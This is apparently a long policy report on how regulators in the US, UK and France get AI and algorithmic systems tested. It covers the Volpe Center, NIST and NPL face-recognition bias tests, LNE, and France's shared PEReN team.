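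The laboratory also retests approved devices after any modification, including software updates, which cause much of the trouble in testing AI. In New Jersey and Florida, drunk-driving defendants argued that updates had disqualified the machines used against them. Volpe tested the updated machines, found that the changes had not affected their performance, and sent staff to testify in court. This is Volpe's own account, but courts tend to examine test reports fairly closely.

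The arrangement works because NHTSA has specified how accurate a breath tester must be, and because manufacturers must submit their devices to get on the list. A self-driving system is much harder to specify because it has to cope with fog, roadworks and a child who runs into the road, and no single number defines adequate performance. A government laboratory could probably test AI systems as Volpe tests breath testers, but a regulator would first have to write an equally clear standard, at least for one narrow function.

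### Has any regulator obtained a finished AI test this way?

Leaving aside the Energy Department's laboratories, which have their own contracting rules, there seems to be no public example of an American regulator using an interagency agreement to obtain a finished test of an AI product or a working tool for running one. Volpe's lane-centring study comes closest, but it only analyses possible failures. The University of Miami's *FDA AI Testbed* project aims to build a platform for continuous testing and monitoring, but the university is not a government agency, and no results seem to be public.

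The lack of any public example suggests that regulators rarely buy AI tests from other agencies. Some tests may be undisclosed, because agencies do not publish all their agreements and a regulator would have good reason to keep a test report confidential during an open investigation. Still, NHTSA publicises its breath-tester lists, and an agency with a successful AI test would probably want Congress to know about it.

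### Why urgent and open-ended work fits badly

An order has to describe the work and its cost before the work begins. This is easy when the FDA wants to measure how often one version of the X-ray software misses a collapsed lung in 5,000 images. If hospitals keep reporting odd results and the FDA wants to know why, the order is much harder to write, because nobody can yet tell whether the work will take two weeks or two years.

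Volpe charges for the hours its staff work rather than a fixed price. It promises its best effort and has to stop if the money runs out, so a regulator with a difficult question may pay in full and still not have an answer. The regulator also cannot redirect the work freely. Money for one Volpe project cannot pay for another, and the department's guidance warns sponsors against agreements that let them direct Volpe's staff on their own. If analysts hired to study a car's steering software discover that the fault lies in its cameras, the regulator and Volpe may have to rewrite the agreement.

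A regulator can reduce these risks by starting with a small project. Volpe has taken projects worth as little as $5,000, and the first task in a statement of work can be to draw up a better plan, according to the Volpe Center's *How to Initiate Work*. The regulator can then decide whether the full project is worth the money.

Negotiating an agreement can also take time, and any time NHTSA spends on it comes out of the agency's 120 days for a preliminary investigation. In 2003 Congress told the White House budget office to examine whether the Economy Act's required comparison with private companies was slowing the use of military aircraft against wildfires, and to speed up the process. It ordered a second review in 2021. Investigations into faulty AI products involve the same paperwork, though they are rarely as urgent as wildfires.

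Volpe can move quickly when most of the preparation is already done. In July 2025, its staff merged two Federal Aviation Administration systems into the software that aviation inspectors use. The work took less than three weeks and finished three months ahead of schedule. The staff had worked on that software for years, so they already knew the system and the customer. The Treasury's standard forms put an agreement's general terms and each order in separate documents, so a regulator could settle the terms before anything goes wrong and then only have to describe and fund the test. Volpe says that it processes signed agreements in about a week, although the sponsor's approvals may take longer. The money also has to arrive before work starts.

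### Do agreements add capacity or only move it?

An agreement may simply move a scarce engineer from one agency's work to another's, as a detail between two federal agencies does. Buying work from Volpe can have the same effect, because an analyst who spends six months on NHTSA's project is not available to the aviation regulator. Fees could in principle pay for more analysts, but federal hiring restrictions limit how far a government centre can grow. Volpe has tried to build its existing staff's skills, and more than 300 of them have taken its AI courses since June 2025. Those courses range from practical work for technicians to an introduction for everyday users, so they have not trained all of these staff to test self-driving cars.

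Borrowing staff from a university under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act adds to the federal government's staff by taking from the university's. Too few people are borrowed this way to make up for a large loss of staff.

The best reply to the objection is that the host may have something the regulator could not build or has little reason to build. Hiring a hundred data scientists would not give the FDA access to 9 million patients. NHTSA could build its own breath-testing robots, but it would gain little by duplicating a laboratory that already serves the police, airlines and railways. In both cases, the regulator gets access to an asset that becomes more useful when several bodies share it.

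This reply is much weaker for the lane-centring study, because the recall and complaint records came from NHTSA and the agency was mostly paying for analysts' time. If NHTSA had been able to hire and keep its own engineers, they could have done similar work and stayed available for later questions.

The regulator also needs some specialists of its own to decide what to ask for and to notice if the report does not answer the question. Volpe helps its sponsors write the statement of work. This is convenient for an agency that is short of experts, but it means that a centre funded by fees helps decide how much work the agency buys. NHTSA is less able to check that now that it has lost some of its self-driving specialists.

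## What have national laboratories produced for regulators?

National laboratories come in two main types. Research laboratories, such as the US Energy Department's 17, study subjects ranging from nuclear weapons to batteries, and some own supercomputers, including Frontier at Oak Ridge and El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore. Measurement laboratories maintain a country's standards for quantities such as length and mass, and test whether instruments and products perform as their makers claim. The United States has the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The United Kingdom has the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), and France has the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE).

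A medical-device regulator that wanted to know how often an AI X-ray system misses a collapsed lung would mainly need good images and a careful method, which measurement laboratories specialise in. It might use a research laboratory to retrain the model or simulate millions of cases. The clearest published record comes from the measurement laboratories, and most of it concerns face recognition.

### How a regulator commissions a laboratory

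An American regulator can order work from an Energy Department laboratory through a Strategic Partnership Project. The regulator describes the work, the department approves it, and the laboratory normally charges its full cost, including overheads. The work must not disrupt the department's own programmes or put the laboratory in direct competition with private companies. The department may therefore turn down a test that a commercial laboratory could run equally well.

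Contractors run almost all of these laboratories, and a contractor may do other business with the company under test. The laboratory may also have helped to develop the technology. A regulator has to check for both conflicts of interest. This is particularly difficult for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) because the Energy Department promotes nuclear power and its laboratories employ many of the country's nuclear specialists. Congress separated nuclear regulation from promotion in 1974, and the NRC has to check its contractors for conflicts.

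A regulator can pay NIST for work through the kind of interagency agreement described above, or read the results of NIST's standing tests for free. NPL, a government-owned company, and LNE, a public body, both sell tests to outside customers. In DirectIndustry's *France's Plans for AI Evaluation*, Stéphane Jourdain, who heads LNE's medical testing division, said that LNE tries to stay impartial by telling developers where a fault lies without prescribing a solution. It also usually acquires its own test data, because a company's data may be biased. But the customer decides what LNE tests. Jourdain said that companies usually want to know whether their AI is effective, and that LNE cannot insist on a safety test.

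### NIST's tests on sealed photographs

NIST has tested face recognition software continuously since 2017. A developer sends NIST a working copy of its algorithm, built to a common format, and NIST runs it on its own computers using photographs from sources such as visa applications and police arrests. Developers never see these photographs, so they cannot train on them. NIST then publishes the error rates under the developer's name. Developers can later submit newer versions for testing.

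NIST's testing system can be used to compare many face recognition algorithms at once. In December 2019 NIST published results by sex, age and race or country of birth for 189 algorithms from 99 developers, based on about 18 million photographs. Many algorithms falsely matched people from some groups 10 to 100 times as often as people from others. These gaps varied widely between algorithms, so a buyer could reduce the problem by choosing an algorithm with smaller gaps.

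At least one regulator has used NIST's results in a case. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, accused IntelliVision of falsely claiming that its face recognition software had no racial or gender bias. The complaint cited NIST's tests, in which the company's algorithms had ranked outside the top hundred for accuracy and their error rates had varied between groups. IntelliVision settled. NIST's programme has therefore reached the last of the four stages. The commission did not have to order a test or negotiate access to the software.

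A standing test is less useful when a regulator wants to know how one particular installation performs. NIST's photographs may be much clearer than a police force's, and the force may use different settings, so somebody has to test the system as the police use it.

### NPL's test of the British police database

British police use face recognition to try to identify people from photographs in the Police National Database. An officer submits a picture, perhaps from a doorbell camera, and the software looks for similar faces among about 19 million custody photographs. Forces run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Home Office, which provides the database jointly with police chiefs, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in winter 2023 to test the software, an algorithm from the company Cognitec.

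National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) sets out the test in detail. NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. The Metropolitan Police had collected them in 2022 to test another company's algorithm. NPL added one custody-style photograph of each volunteer to about 180,000 real custody photographs, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, black and white people. It then ran two sets of searches:

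- In 3,513 searches, the person was in the database, so the software should have found them.
- In 3,914 searches, NPL had left the person's photograph out, so any match was false.

The software gives each possible match a similarity score, and the police can set a threshold below which it returns nothing. With no threshold, it put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But it also returned somebody when the right person was not there. A higher threshold removes false matches but also some correct ones.

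| Threshold | Right person found | False match, white people | False match, Asian people | False match, black people | False match, black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

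The 9.9% false match rate that Mary-Ann Stephenson of the equality commission quoted to Parliament was for black women at a threshold of 0.80. The rate for black men at that threshold was 0.4%, so the average for black people hides how much higher the rate was for black women. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software missed 13% of the black people it should have found, compared with 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people.

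The gap between groups is much too large to be due to chance, but some of these figures are imprecise. The test included 60 black women, so the true rate behind the 9.9% could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%. The rate for white people at the 0.80 setting probably reflects a single false match. A second would have halved the ratio reported by newspapers and campaigners, who have said that the software is about 100 times as likely to produce a false match for some groups as for white people.

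A false match mainly harms the person whose custody photograph the software returns, since that person may become a suspect. NPL estimated the race and sex of those people, assuming the police searched for the same mix of people as they arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, black women would be 9% of the false top matches, although they made up 1% of arrests in NPL's figures. White men would be 29% of the false top matches, although they made up 69% of arrests.

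Real searches are probably harder than NPL's. Its test photographs were mostly sharp and well lit, while CCTV images may be blurred or dark. The police database is also about 100 times as large, which gives the software more strangers to confuse with the person it is looking for. Even if only 1% of its photographs were of black women, the database would hold 190,000 such photographs, compared with 30,000 in the test. On the other hand, police officers are supposed to check every match, and NPL tested only the software, so it did not measure how many errors officers catch.

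### What the police and regulators did with the results

In September 2024, long before the public knew, police chiefs learned of the bias that NPL had found, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold enough to reduce the bias significantly. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were losing leads. The council reversed its decision the following month.

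The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces were using. But the Home Office had said that at the police setting, the software found the right person in over 99% of the test searches. In NPL's results, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. The police were therefore probably accepting a false match rate of around 10% or more for black women.

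NPL finished its report in October 2025, and the Home Office published it on 4 December. The ICO had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this "disappointing", given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and asked for urgent clarity. Three months later, the ICO was in "ongoing dialogue" with the Home Office, according to its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The ICO also told all police forces to test routinely for bias.

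In August 2026 the ICO published a report on its audits of five police forces. It made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. One area for improvement was checking systems' accuracy and reducing bias. NPL's findings may have influenced this work, but the ICO had begun auditing forces before it knew about the findings. The ICO does not seem to have taken enforcement action against the Home Office over the algorithm.

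The equality commission has worked on face recognition, but mainly on live systems, which scan passers-by. In August 2025, before NPL's report came out, it got permission to intervene in a court case about the Metropolitan Police's live system, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police use of facial recognition technology must comply with human rights*. The commission does not seem to have taken formal action over the police database either.

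In *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter to the home secretary, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether police forces were still using the old algorithm and whether anything stopped them from using it, or its replacement, at biased settings. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey. The committee had since heard allegations that men from ethnic minorities were wrongfully arrested after face recognition errors, including one arrest after NPL's report.

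The Home Office's main defence was that trained officers check every match. It asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. They found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead and needed further enquiries before an arrest, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which cites the Guardian. They also found that the algorithm still wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often.

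The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, which it says is accurate and unbiased. It had planned to try it in live police work in early 2026, but said in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces could start using it in 2027. That would be more than two years after police chiefs first heard about the bias.

There is no public sign that a regulator has relied on the results of NPL's test in a decision. The police relied on them for a month, during which they raised the threshold. Because the Home Office both commissioned the test and provides the system, it could wait more than a year before telling the ICO. Police bodies also commissioned NPL's test of a live system, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*. The ICO could in principle pay NPL for a test of its own,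 but it would need access to the software and a suitable set of photographs.

The government plans to create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a police force from using a technology, and to require police technologies to pass independent tests for bias. William Webster, the biometrics commissioner, welcomed the plans but asked in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) whether the watchdog would have enough money and specialist expertise. The watchdog would also need a right to see test results as soon as they exist. In December 2025, Webster had urged the Home Office to consider how to keep regulators promptly informed of relevant research.

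### Who LNE's evaluations are for

According to LNE (2025), the laboratory had completed more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems by early 2025, covering language processing, image processing and robotics. It has evaluated AI since 2008, an average of about 90 evaluations a year, which is far more than most regulators could carry out.

LNE does not say how many of the 1,500 were for regulators, but probably few were. When DirectIndustry asked Jourdain in May 2024 who came to LNE for evaluations, Jourdain named companies that wanted to advertise an independent evaluation of their product and others that wanted to compare products before buying one. Many of the comparisons took place in research projects. Jourdain mentioned legal requirements only as something that might bring in customers later.

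A regulator could still benefit from this work. LNE's staff have practised every step, from defining a task to collecting data, labelling it and choosing a measure of success. For robots that reduce pesticide use, for example, they needed thousands of close-up photographs of crops and an agronomist to mark which plants were weeds. LNE also has expensive equipment, including LEIA Immersion, a laboratory where robots move through projected scenes of hospitals or vineyards. It cost about 1.5 million, presumably in euros. LNE plans to offer small companies discounts of 20 to 40%, with help from European funding. It also takes part in European Union testing facilities.

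Since January 2025, LNE has been one of four members of INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security. One of INESIA's three missions is to support regulation, so LNE's public work may grow. A regulator that orders a test will have to ask whether LNE has already tested the same product for its manufacturer and, if so, who owns the results.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

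In July 2026 NIST extended its sealed-data method to other kinds of AI. In its AI Technology Evaluation programme, data providers each contribute a private dataset and a task for AI models to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST tests on all the contributed datasets (NIST, 2026). NIST publishes each named model's scores and their uncertainty.

The first three tasks use images from quantum devices, genomics and public-safety video. NIST launched the programme with results from one model and plans to grow it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tests. In the first phase it will accept only "a very limited number" of new tests and models.

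The programme is for researchers, developers and organisations with data. NIST does not mention regulators among its users, but its *FAQs* say that anyone who follows the rules can take part. For example, the FDA and Veterans Affairs could submit chest X-rays and ask which models miss the fewest collapsed lungs. They would get a careful comparison without building a test laboratory, and NIST would protect the images as controlled government information.

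Regulators would not learn from NIST whether a particular hospital's product was safe, because NIST tests only the models. Participation is also voluntary, so a manufacturer with a poor product can decline to take part. NIST warns that a model's scores on the few current tasks may not carry over to new data.

### Nuclear and aviation work

The best-known AI work that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done with an Energy Department laboratory is a report by Idaho National Laboratory on AI in operating nuclear plants, which the NRC published in 2022. The report surveyed AI techniques, the plant records that could be used to train them and how operators might use them. It did not test a product that a plant owner wanted to install. In 2023 the NRC followed it with a strategy for preparing to review such products.

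A survey like this is a sensible first step for a regulator that has not yet received many applications. A product test would raise harder questions about independence, because Idaho National Laboratory also develops tools to help existing plants run more cheaply. The NRC might need another lab to test a tool that the Idaho lab had helped create.

In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on MITRE, a nonprofit organisation that has run a research centre for it since 1990. The centre is in a special category that the government funds over the long term. It can see sensitive government data, but in return it must avoid conflicts of interest and may not compete with private companies for ordinary contracts. This arrangement suits investigations that keep changing direction, because the FAA is already working with people who know its systems.

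The FAA runs air traffic control as well as certifying aircraft, and much of MITRE's work helps it manage traffic. An AI tool that transcribes controllers' radio conversations would be equipment for the FAA's own use, not a product for it to certify, such as an AI system that lands a plane. On certification, the FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024, which is a plan for future guidance and research. It is unclear whether MITRE has tested an AI product for certification. The FAA and the NRC might not publish such a test, because it could contain a manufacturer's secrets.

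### Where measurement laboratories suit regulators

Measurement laboratories do their best work on products that have one task with a clear right answer. A face search either finds the right person or doesn't, so NPL could follow an international standard for testing biometric systems and count the errors. It also tested an Idemia algorithm that the Home Office intends to use in a new national service. That algorithm found everybody and made no false matches at a range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. A regulator with this result could reasonably ask why police should keep using the older algorithm.

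Published error rates also help a regulator challenge vague assurances. The Home Office said the old algorithm was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". NPL's published figures show that those circumstances probably included the setting the police used.

General-purpose models are harder to test this way. A chatbot can word a good answer in many ways, and a regulator may care about things that are hard to count, such as whether it encourages a vulnerable person to stop taking medicine. Jourdain expected generative AI to need its own testing methods. The developer of a leading general-purpose model may also refuse to let its weights leave its own servers, whereas face recognition companies are willing to give NIST a copy of their software. The laboratory would then have to reveal its sealed questions by sending them to the developer.

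The police test was also slow. NPL's findings reached police chiefs within about a year, but two years passed before the public saw them. Most of the delay came after NPL had found the bias, so a duty to publish would have helped more than a faster laboratory. But even a year is too long for a product that changes every few weeks.

Cognitec's latest software was version 5.9 when NPL's report came out, and the company said its upgrades had greatly reduced the bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. NPL's test was still relevant because the police were using version 5.5. If the police had kept their software up to date, the results would have described a product they no longer used. A laboratory can deal with this by keeping its sealed images and rerunning the test on each new version, as NIST does for face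 recognition. This is much cheaper than designing a new test, but a regulator would have to require companies to submit every significant update.

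## Can one technical team serve many regulators?

A measurement laboratory helps most once a regulator knows what to measure. Before that, someone has to try out the system, read its documentation, and work out which of the regulator's concerns a test could settle. Few regulators can keep a full team for this, so France gives them one to share, the Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique (PEReN). This state centre of expertise for digital regulation employs data scientists and software developers who build tools and run tests for ministries and independent regulators, and advise them.

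### How PEReN works

The French government created PEReN by decree in August 2020. Law 2021-1382 of October 2021 opened PEReN to independent authorities, and decree 2022-603 of April 2022 listed the ones that may use it. According to PEReN's *Rapport d’activité 2022*, they include Arcom, which regulates broadcasting and online content; the data protection authority CNIL; the competition authority; and the Défenseur des droits, who handles discrimination complaints. Every authority given this option asked to take part in 2022.

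The law also lets PEReN run its own experiments to develop tools that regulators might need. In these experiments, it may automatically collect data that anyone can see on an online platform. This gives it black-box access without the company's cooperation, but no access to the company's logs or model.

The decree covers "online platforms", which French consumer law defines as services that rank other people's content or connect buyers with sellers. A chatbot that writes its own answers fits that definition awkwardly. The French Ministry of the Economy's 2025 draft, *Decree Amending Decree No 2022-603 of 21 April 2022*, would replace the term with the broader "digital services" and allow PEReN to collect data for public research as well as experiments. It is unclear whether the government has adopted the draft.

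PEReN answers jointly to the ministers for the economy, communication and digital affairs. It does not charge the bodies it helps, and says it works entirely from its own resources. But it had no budget line of its own at the end of 2023, according to its *Rapport d'activité 2023*. It started with money from two government modernisation funds, and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprises (DGE) has since paid for its staff and running costs. PEReN asked for a permanent budget in its 2022 and 2023 reports.

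Ministries and regulators propose projects for PEReN's annual work programme, PEReN takes on some of them, and the supervising ministers approve the programme. In 2022 they approved about sixty projects, according to ActuIA (2022). PEReN also accepts some unforeseen requests, and it meets all its partners twice a year. A project may produce software, a written note or advice. PEReN and its partners can agree to extend a project, postpone it to the following year or suspend it because priorities have changed or its legal basis needs more work.

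PEReN worked on 70 projects in 2022 and launched 70 in 2023. Its key figures show staff growth relative to 2021 but no headcount. The team is small, though, and its director, Nicolas Deffieux, told ActuIA that it had "modest means in view of its missions". If it had 25 people, for example, and took on 70 projects a year, each project would get about four months of one person's time on average. That is enough to examine an app or write a prototype, but a test like the National Physical Laboratory's study of face recognition would need as much staff time as several average projects.

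### What regulators have done with its work

PEReN's best-documented contribution to a regulator's decision concerns age checks on pornographic websites. A site can avoid identifying its visitors by asking them to tick a box instead of showing an identity card, but it then has no useful evidence of their age. In 2022 PEReN reviewed the methods then in use and consulted large social networks. It found that almost no online service checked ages reliably while respecting privacy.

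PEReN then built a prototype with CNIL and Olivier Blazy, a professor at the École Polytechnique. It relies on "double anonymity", meaning that nobody holds both the visitor's identity and the list of sites they visit. The site gives the visitor a random challenge. The visitor takes the challenge to an organisation that already knows their age, such as a bank, and the organisation signs it without learning which site it came from. The site can then check the signature and admit the visitor without learning their name.

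Under a 2024 law, Arcom had to set minimum technical requirements for these age checks, and PEReN helped draft them. Arcom consulted the public on a first version in April 2024 and adopted the standard that October. The standard requires pornographic sites to offer at least one double-anonymity method. PEReN's work has therefore reached the last of the four stages of evidence, although Arcom used it to write a rule rather than to judge a particular company's product. PEReN was also not evaluating AI, because its prototype only verifies a signature, whereas some other age checks use AI to estimate a person's age from their face.

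PEReN's work with Arcep, the telecoms regulator, is closer to AI testing. Arcep enforces the European Union's open internet rules in France, and wanted to know whether AI assistants that answer questions directly would reduce people's choice of what they see online. It interviewed about fifty experts, and PEReN ran technical tests on several generative AI services, according to Arcep's *Open internet*. Arcep's resulting report, *Generative AI* (2026), examines how these services affect freedom of choice, the diversity of content and innovation.

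Arcep used this work to support six recommendations, which are advice rather than regulatory decisions. It could not have used the work to fine a chatbot company under the open internet rules, because those rules apply to internet access providers. The test results may matter more if lawmakers extend the rules to AI services.

In 2025, the two bodies also jointly studied what determines how much energy several AI models use to answer a prompt. Arcep (2026) included the work in a May report on generative AI and the environment. Again, the research was for a regulator that had no immediate decision to make.

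PEReN has examined AI more critically for ministries. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would oblige online services to detect images of child sexual abuse, including in private messages. French ministries had to decide what position to take, so PEReN analysed how well detection algorithms could perform and how they would affect encryption. It also built demonstrations of how people could evade the algorithms or repurpose them. The error rates matter because these systems would scan so many images. If a service checked a billion innocent images and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would have a million false alarms.

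PEReN says that these methods would work on other AI systems that recognise or classify content. A regulator could use them to check whether a platform's filter for violent videos is as reliable as the platform claims. PEReN has not publicly reported that any such test has led to a penalty or a product change. But it leaves some highly confidential projects out of its annual reports, and an investigation of a named company could well be one of them.

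### The support role planned under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires each member state to name the authorities that will enforce it. France plans to name about fifteen, and the government wants all of them to be able to call on PEReN and on ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. It proposed this in an amendment to a bill that adapts French law to many European rules. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, adopted the amendment on 17 February 2026.

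CNIL and Arcom can already use PEReN, so the amendment would matter more to authorities that have little to do with online platforms. The table lists some of the tasks senators assigned that day, along with the outside knowledge a PEReN data scientist would probably need for a test.

| Authority | AI systems it would check | What a test would need from outside PEReN |
|---|---|---|
| ANSM, the medicines and devices agency | Medical devices and diagnostic tests | Patient data, and clinicians to say what it shows |
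| ACPR, the banking and insurance supervisor | Systems that judge people's creditworthiness or set their prices | Loan and claims records, and people who understand lending |
| CNIL | Biometric systems and systems used in democratic processes | Face images or other biometric data from different groups |
| DGCCRF, the consumer protection directorate | Toys, among others | Evidence about how children actually use them |
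| The housing directorate | Safety components in lifts | Lift engineers and fault records |
| The highest administrative, civil and audit courts | Systems that courts use in their judicial work | Case files and judges |

ANSSI's specialists could look for ways to break into a lift's control software or steal the data behind a credit score, while PEReN examined whether the AI gave the right answers. Another part of the same bill gives ANSSI a similar role supporting the radio-frequency agency, which would check the cybersecurity of digital products, according to the Sénat's *Ddadue 2026* (2026).

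Several senators doubted that the authorities would have enough resources. Catherine Morin-Desailly, who sits on CNIL's board, asked what the government would give CNIL and other authorities that were already stretched. The industry minister, Sébastien Martin, replied that they could pool resources through PEReN and ANSSI. He announced no extra money for PEReN. If none comes, a team that reported 70 projects a year will serve several new groups of customers with roughly the same number of staff.

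Thomas Dossus, a Green senator, objected that fifteen authorities would be hard to understand and asked whether a dedicated AI regulator would be better. He also proposed a compromise with five authorities but withdrew it. Senators from several parties complained that the government had tabled a dozen amendments late and without an impact assessment, so nobody had estimated how much work the new authorities would send to PEReN.

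Parliament has not approved the plan. The bill was still not law when the government tabled a new 52-article bill that again covers the AI Act, according to actuEL Direction juridique's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain*. As of early December 2026, PEReN's general role under the AI Act has therefore only been announced. PEReN itself is operating and, like LNE, belongs to INESIA.

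### Britain's proposed hub and its regulators' forum

The Alan Turing Institute proposed something similar for Britain in 2022, an "AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub" housed in a politically independent centre of AI expertise. The institute had interviewed regulators and found that bodies of all sizes lacked skills and that many faced the same problems separately. The hub would bring regulators together, research risks that crossed their remits, and give them access to training and specialists.

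Unlike PEReN, the proposed hub would have focused more on research, coordination and skills than on writing software for a regulator's next case. It would also have stood outside government, whereas three ministers supervise PEReN. The Turing Institute had an interest in the hub being independent, because it was an obvious candidate to host an independent centre of AI expertise. Still, the people it interviewed had good reason to want help from outside the ministries, since British regulators also oversee how the government uses AI.

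Nobody seems to have built the hub. The government's 2023 plans for AI regulation put central functions, such as monitoring risks across the economy, inside government instead. The Joint Committee on Human Rights later found that no single body coordinates the regulators, so these functions do not seem to have made up for the lack of a hub.

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum is the nearest thing to the hub. The Competition and Markets Authority, the ICO and Ofcom founded it in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in 2021. It has a small central team but no legal powers, and it cannot direct its members. The members compare plans, study new technologies together and try to avoid giving companies contradictory instructions. In 2022 they published joint papers on the harms and benefits of algorithms and on how regulators and others might audit them.

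The forum's most practical AI project was the AI and Digital Hub, a one-year advice service that opened in April 2024. A company with a new product could ask one question and get a joint answer if the matter concerned at least two of the four regulators. The service helped companies understand the rules but did not test their products or lend engineers to regulators, so it differed from the Turing Institute's similarly named proposal.

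The forum's membership also limits how much it can ease the staff shortage. Its four members are among Britain's larger regulators, and neither the equality commission nor the MHRA belongs to it. Smaller regulators can read the forum's papers, but two borrowed data scientists would help the equality commission more.

French regulators may have the opposite problem, in that they have a shared team but do not always work closely together. The think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) urged them to move beyond exchanging information towards joint operations, and to make it easier for one authority to reuse what another has learned in an investigation. A shared team alone cannot solve this. If PEReN examines an app's code for the competition authority and finds a privacy fault, secrecy rules may prevent its staff from telling CNIL. The government's AI Act amendment also provides for authorities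 to exchange information, partly so that two of them do not both punish a company for the same fault.

### Digital service teams in the United States

The American government had two well-known shared teams of engineers. The US Digital Service, founded in 2014, grew out of the emergency repair of HealthCare.gov, the website where people buy health insurance. It was part of the White House and sent small groups of engineers and designers into agencies to fix important services. The other team, 18F, began the same year in the General Services Administration. It helped agencies build websites and software, and taught them to buy technology in smaller, less risky pieces.

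Agencies paid 18F for its time, as the transport department's agencies pay the Volpe Center. This gave 18F a reason to finish work that its customers valued, but it struggled to cover its costs. The General Services Administration's inspector general found in 2016 that 18F had lost about $32 million since its launch and that its staff spent much of their time on work it could not bill for. PEReN avoids this problem because it doesn't charge, but this also means that no price discourages regulators from asking for more than they need.

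18F worked for at least one regulator, the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law. It helped the commission rebuild its website and make records of political donations easier to search. The work was useful to journalists and voters, and probably to the commission's own investigators, but it did not involve testing a product from a company the commission oversees. Neither 18F nor the US Digital Service seems to have evaluated a company's AI system for a regulator.

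Both teams lost their old roles in early 2025. On 20 January President Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service and made it the base for the Department of Government Efficiency. In February the new leadership dismissed dozens of the original staff, and another 21 resigned in protest. On 1 March the General Services Administration closed 18F and laid off its roughly 90 employees. Agencies with unfinished 18F projects had to find help elsewhere, while hiring restrictions made it hard to recruit their own engineers.

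In December 2025 the federal personnel office, OPM, announced the US Tech Force, a programme to recruit about 1,000 technologists, many early in their careers, to work on AI and software projects in federal agencies for up to two years. OPM also invited technology companies to send experienced managers on temporary leave. Tech Force recruits join separate agencies, so the programme, unlike PEReN, does not keep a permanent team that any regulator can call on.

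It is unclear whether the Tech Force has placed anyone with a regulator to test regulated companies' AI. Managers on leave from those companies would be an awkward choice for this work, and a regulator could not borrow them under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. A regulator could still use the programme's other recruits to organise test data or build secure computing systems.

### Whether engineers who build services can evaluate AI

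Much of the technical work is the same for every regulator. An engineer who has run a public website knows how to read logs, reproduce a fault, record which version of the software is running, and check whether two databases define "adult" the same way. In the earlier X-ray example, this engineer might be the first to find that the software misreads files from the new machines.

People who are good at building digital services may still design bad tests. They usually want to get something working for most users and then improve it. An evaluation that has to survive a legal challenge also needs statisticians and people with investigative experience, and a digital service team may have neither.

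PEReN was set up for regulatory work, so it looks for recruits with experience in auditing algorithms. Its staff are mostly engineers and people with doctorates. In 2023 it tested generative AI services in real conditions, examined models whose weights are public, and built tools to detect fake content. It also builds tools for the public, such as a prototype browser extension that warns people about fraudulent websites. The director's claim that the team can both make and analyse technology seems fair, although the evidence for it comes more from prototypes and studies than from published tests of companies' AI.

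A shared technical team can also face a conflict of interest if it helps to design a technology and then advises a regulator on it. PEReN helped to invent a double-anonymity age check and then helped Arcom write a standard that requires one. If a company later offered a different method that protected privacy equally well, PEReN would have a stake in its own design while advising on the alternative. Arcom could ask CNIL or an outside laboratory for a second opinion, but a small regulator with no technical staff might not realise that it needed one.

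### What regulators gain and lose by sharing a team

Small regulators gain the most from a shared team. A data scientist who works alone at an equality commission has nobody to check their code, and the commission loses all its technical expertise when they leave. In a team of 25, colleagues can review each other's work and take over an unfinished project. The team can also employ specialists in narrow subjects, such as how to collect data from mobile apps, whom no single regulator would need all year.

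A shared team may also find it easier to hire. PEReN offers varied work and some of the attractions of a university. It registered as a research organisation in 2022, publishes its methods, and has hosted a doctoral student jointly with two national research bodies and the University of Rennes. It told its ministers that it could attract highly qualified people but that competition for them was particularly strong. It hoped that a January 2024 government policy on pay for digital jobs would help. Interesting projects cost the government less than high salaries, but they probably won't keep everyone who gets an offer from an AI company.

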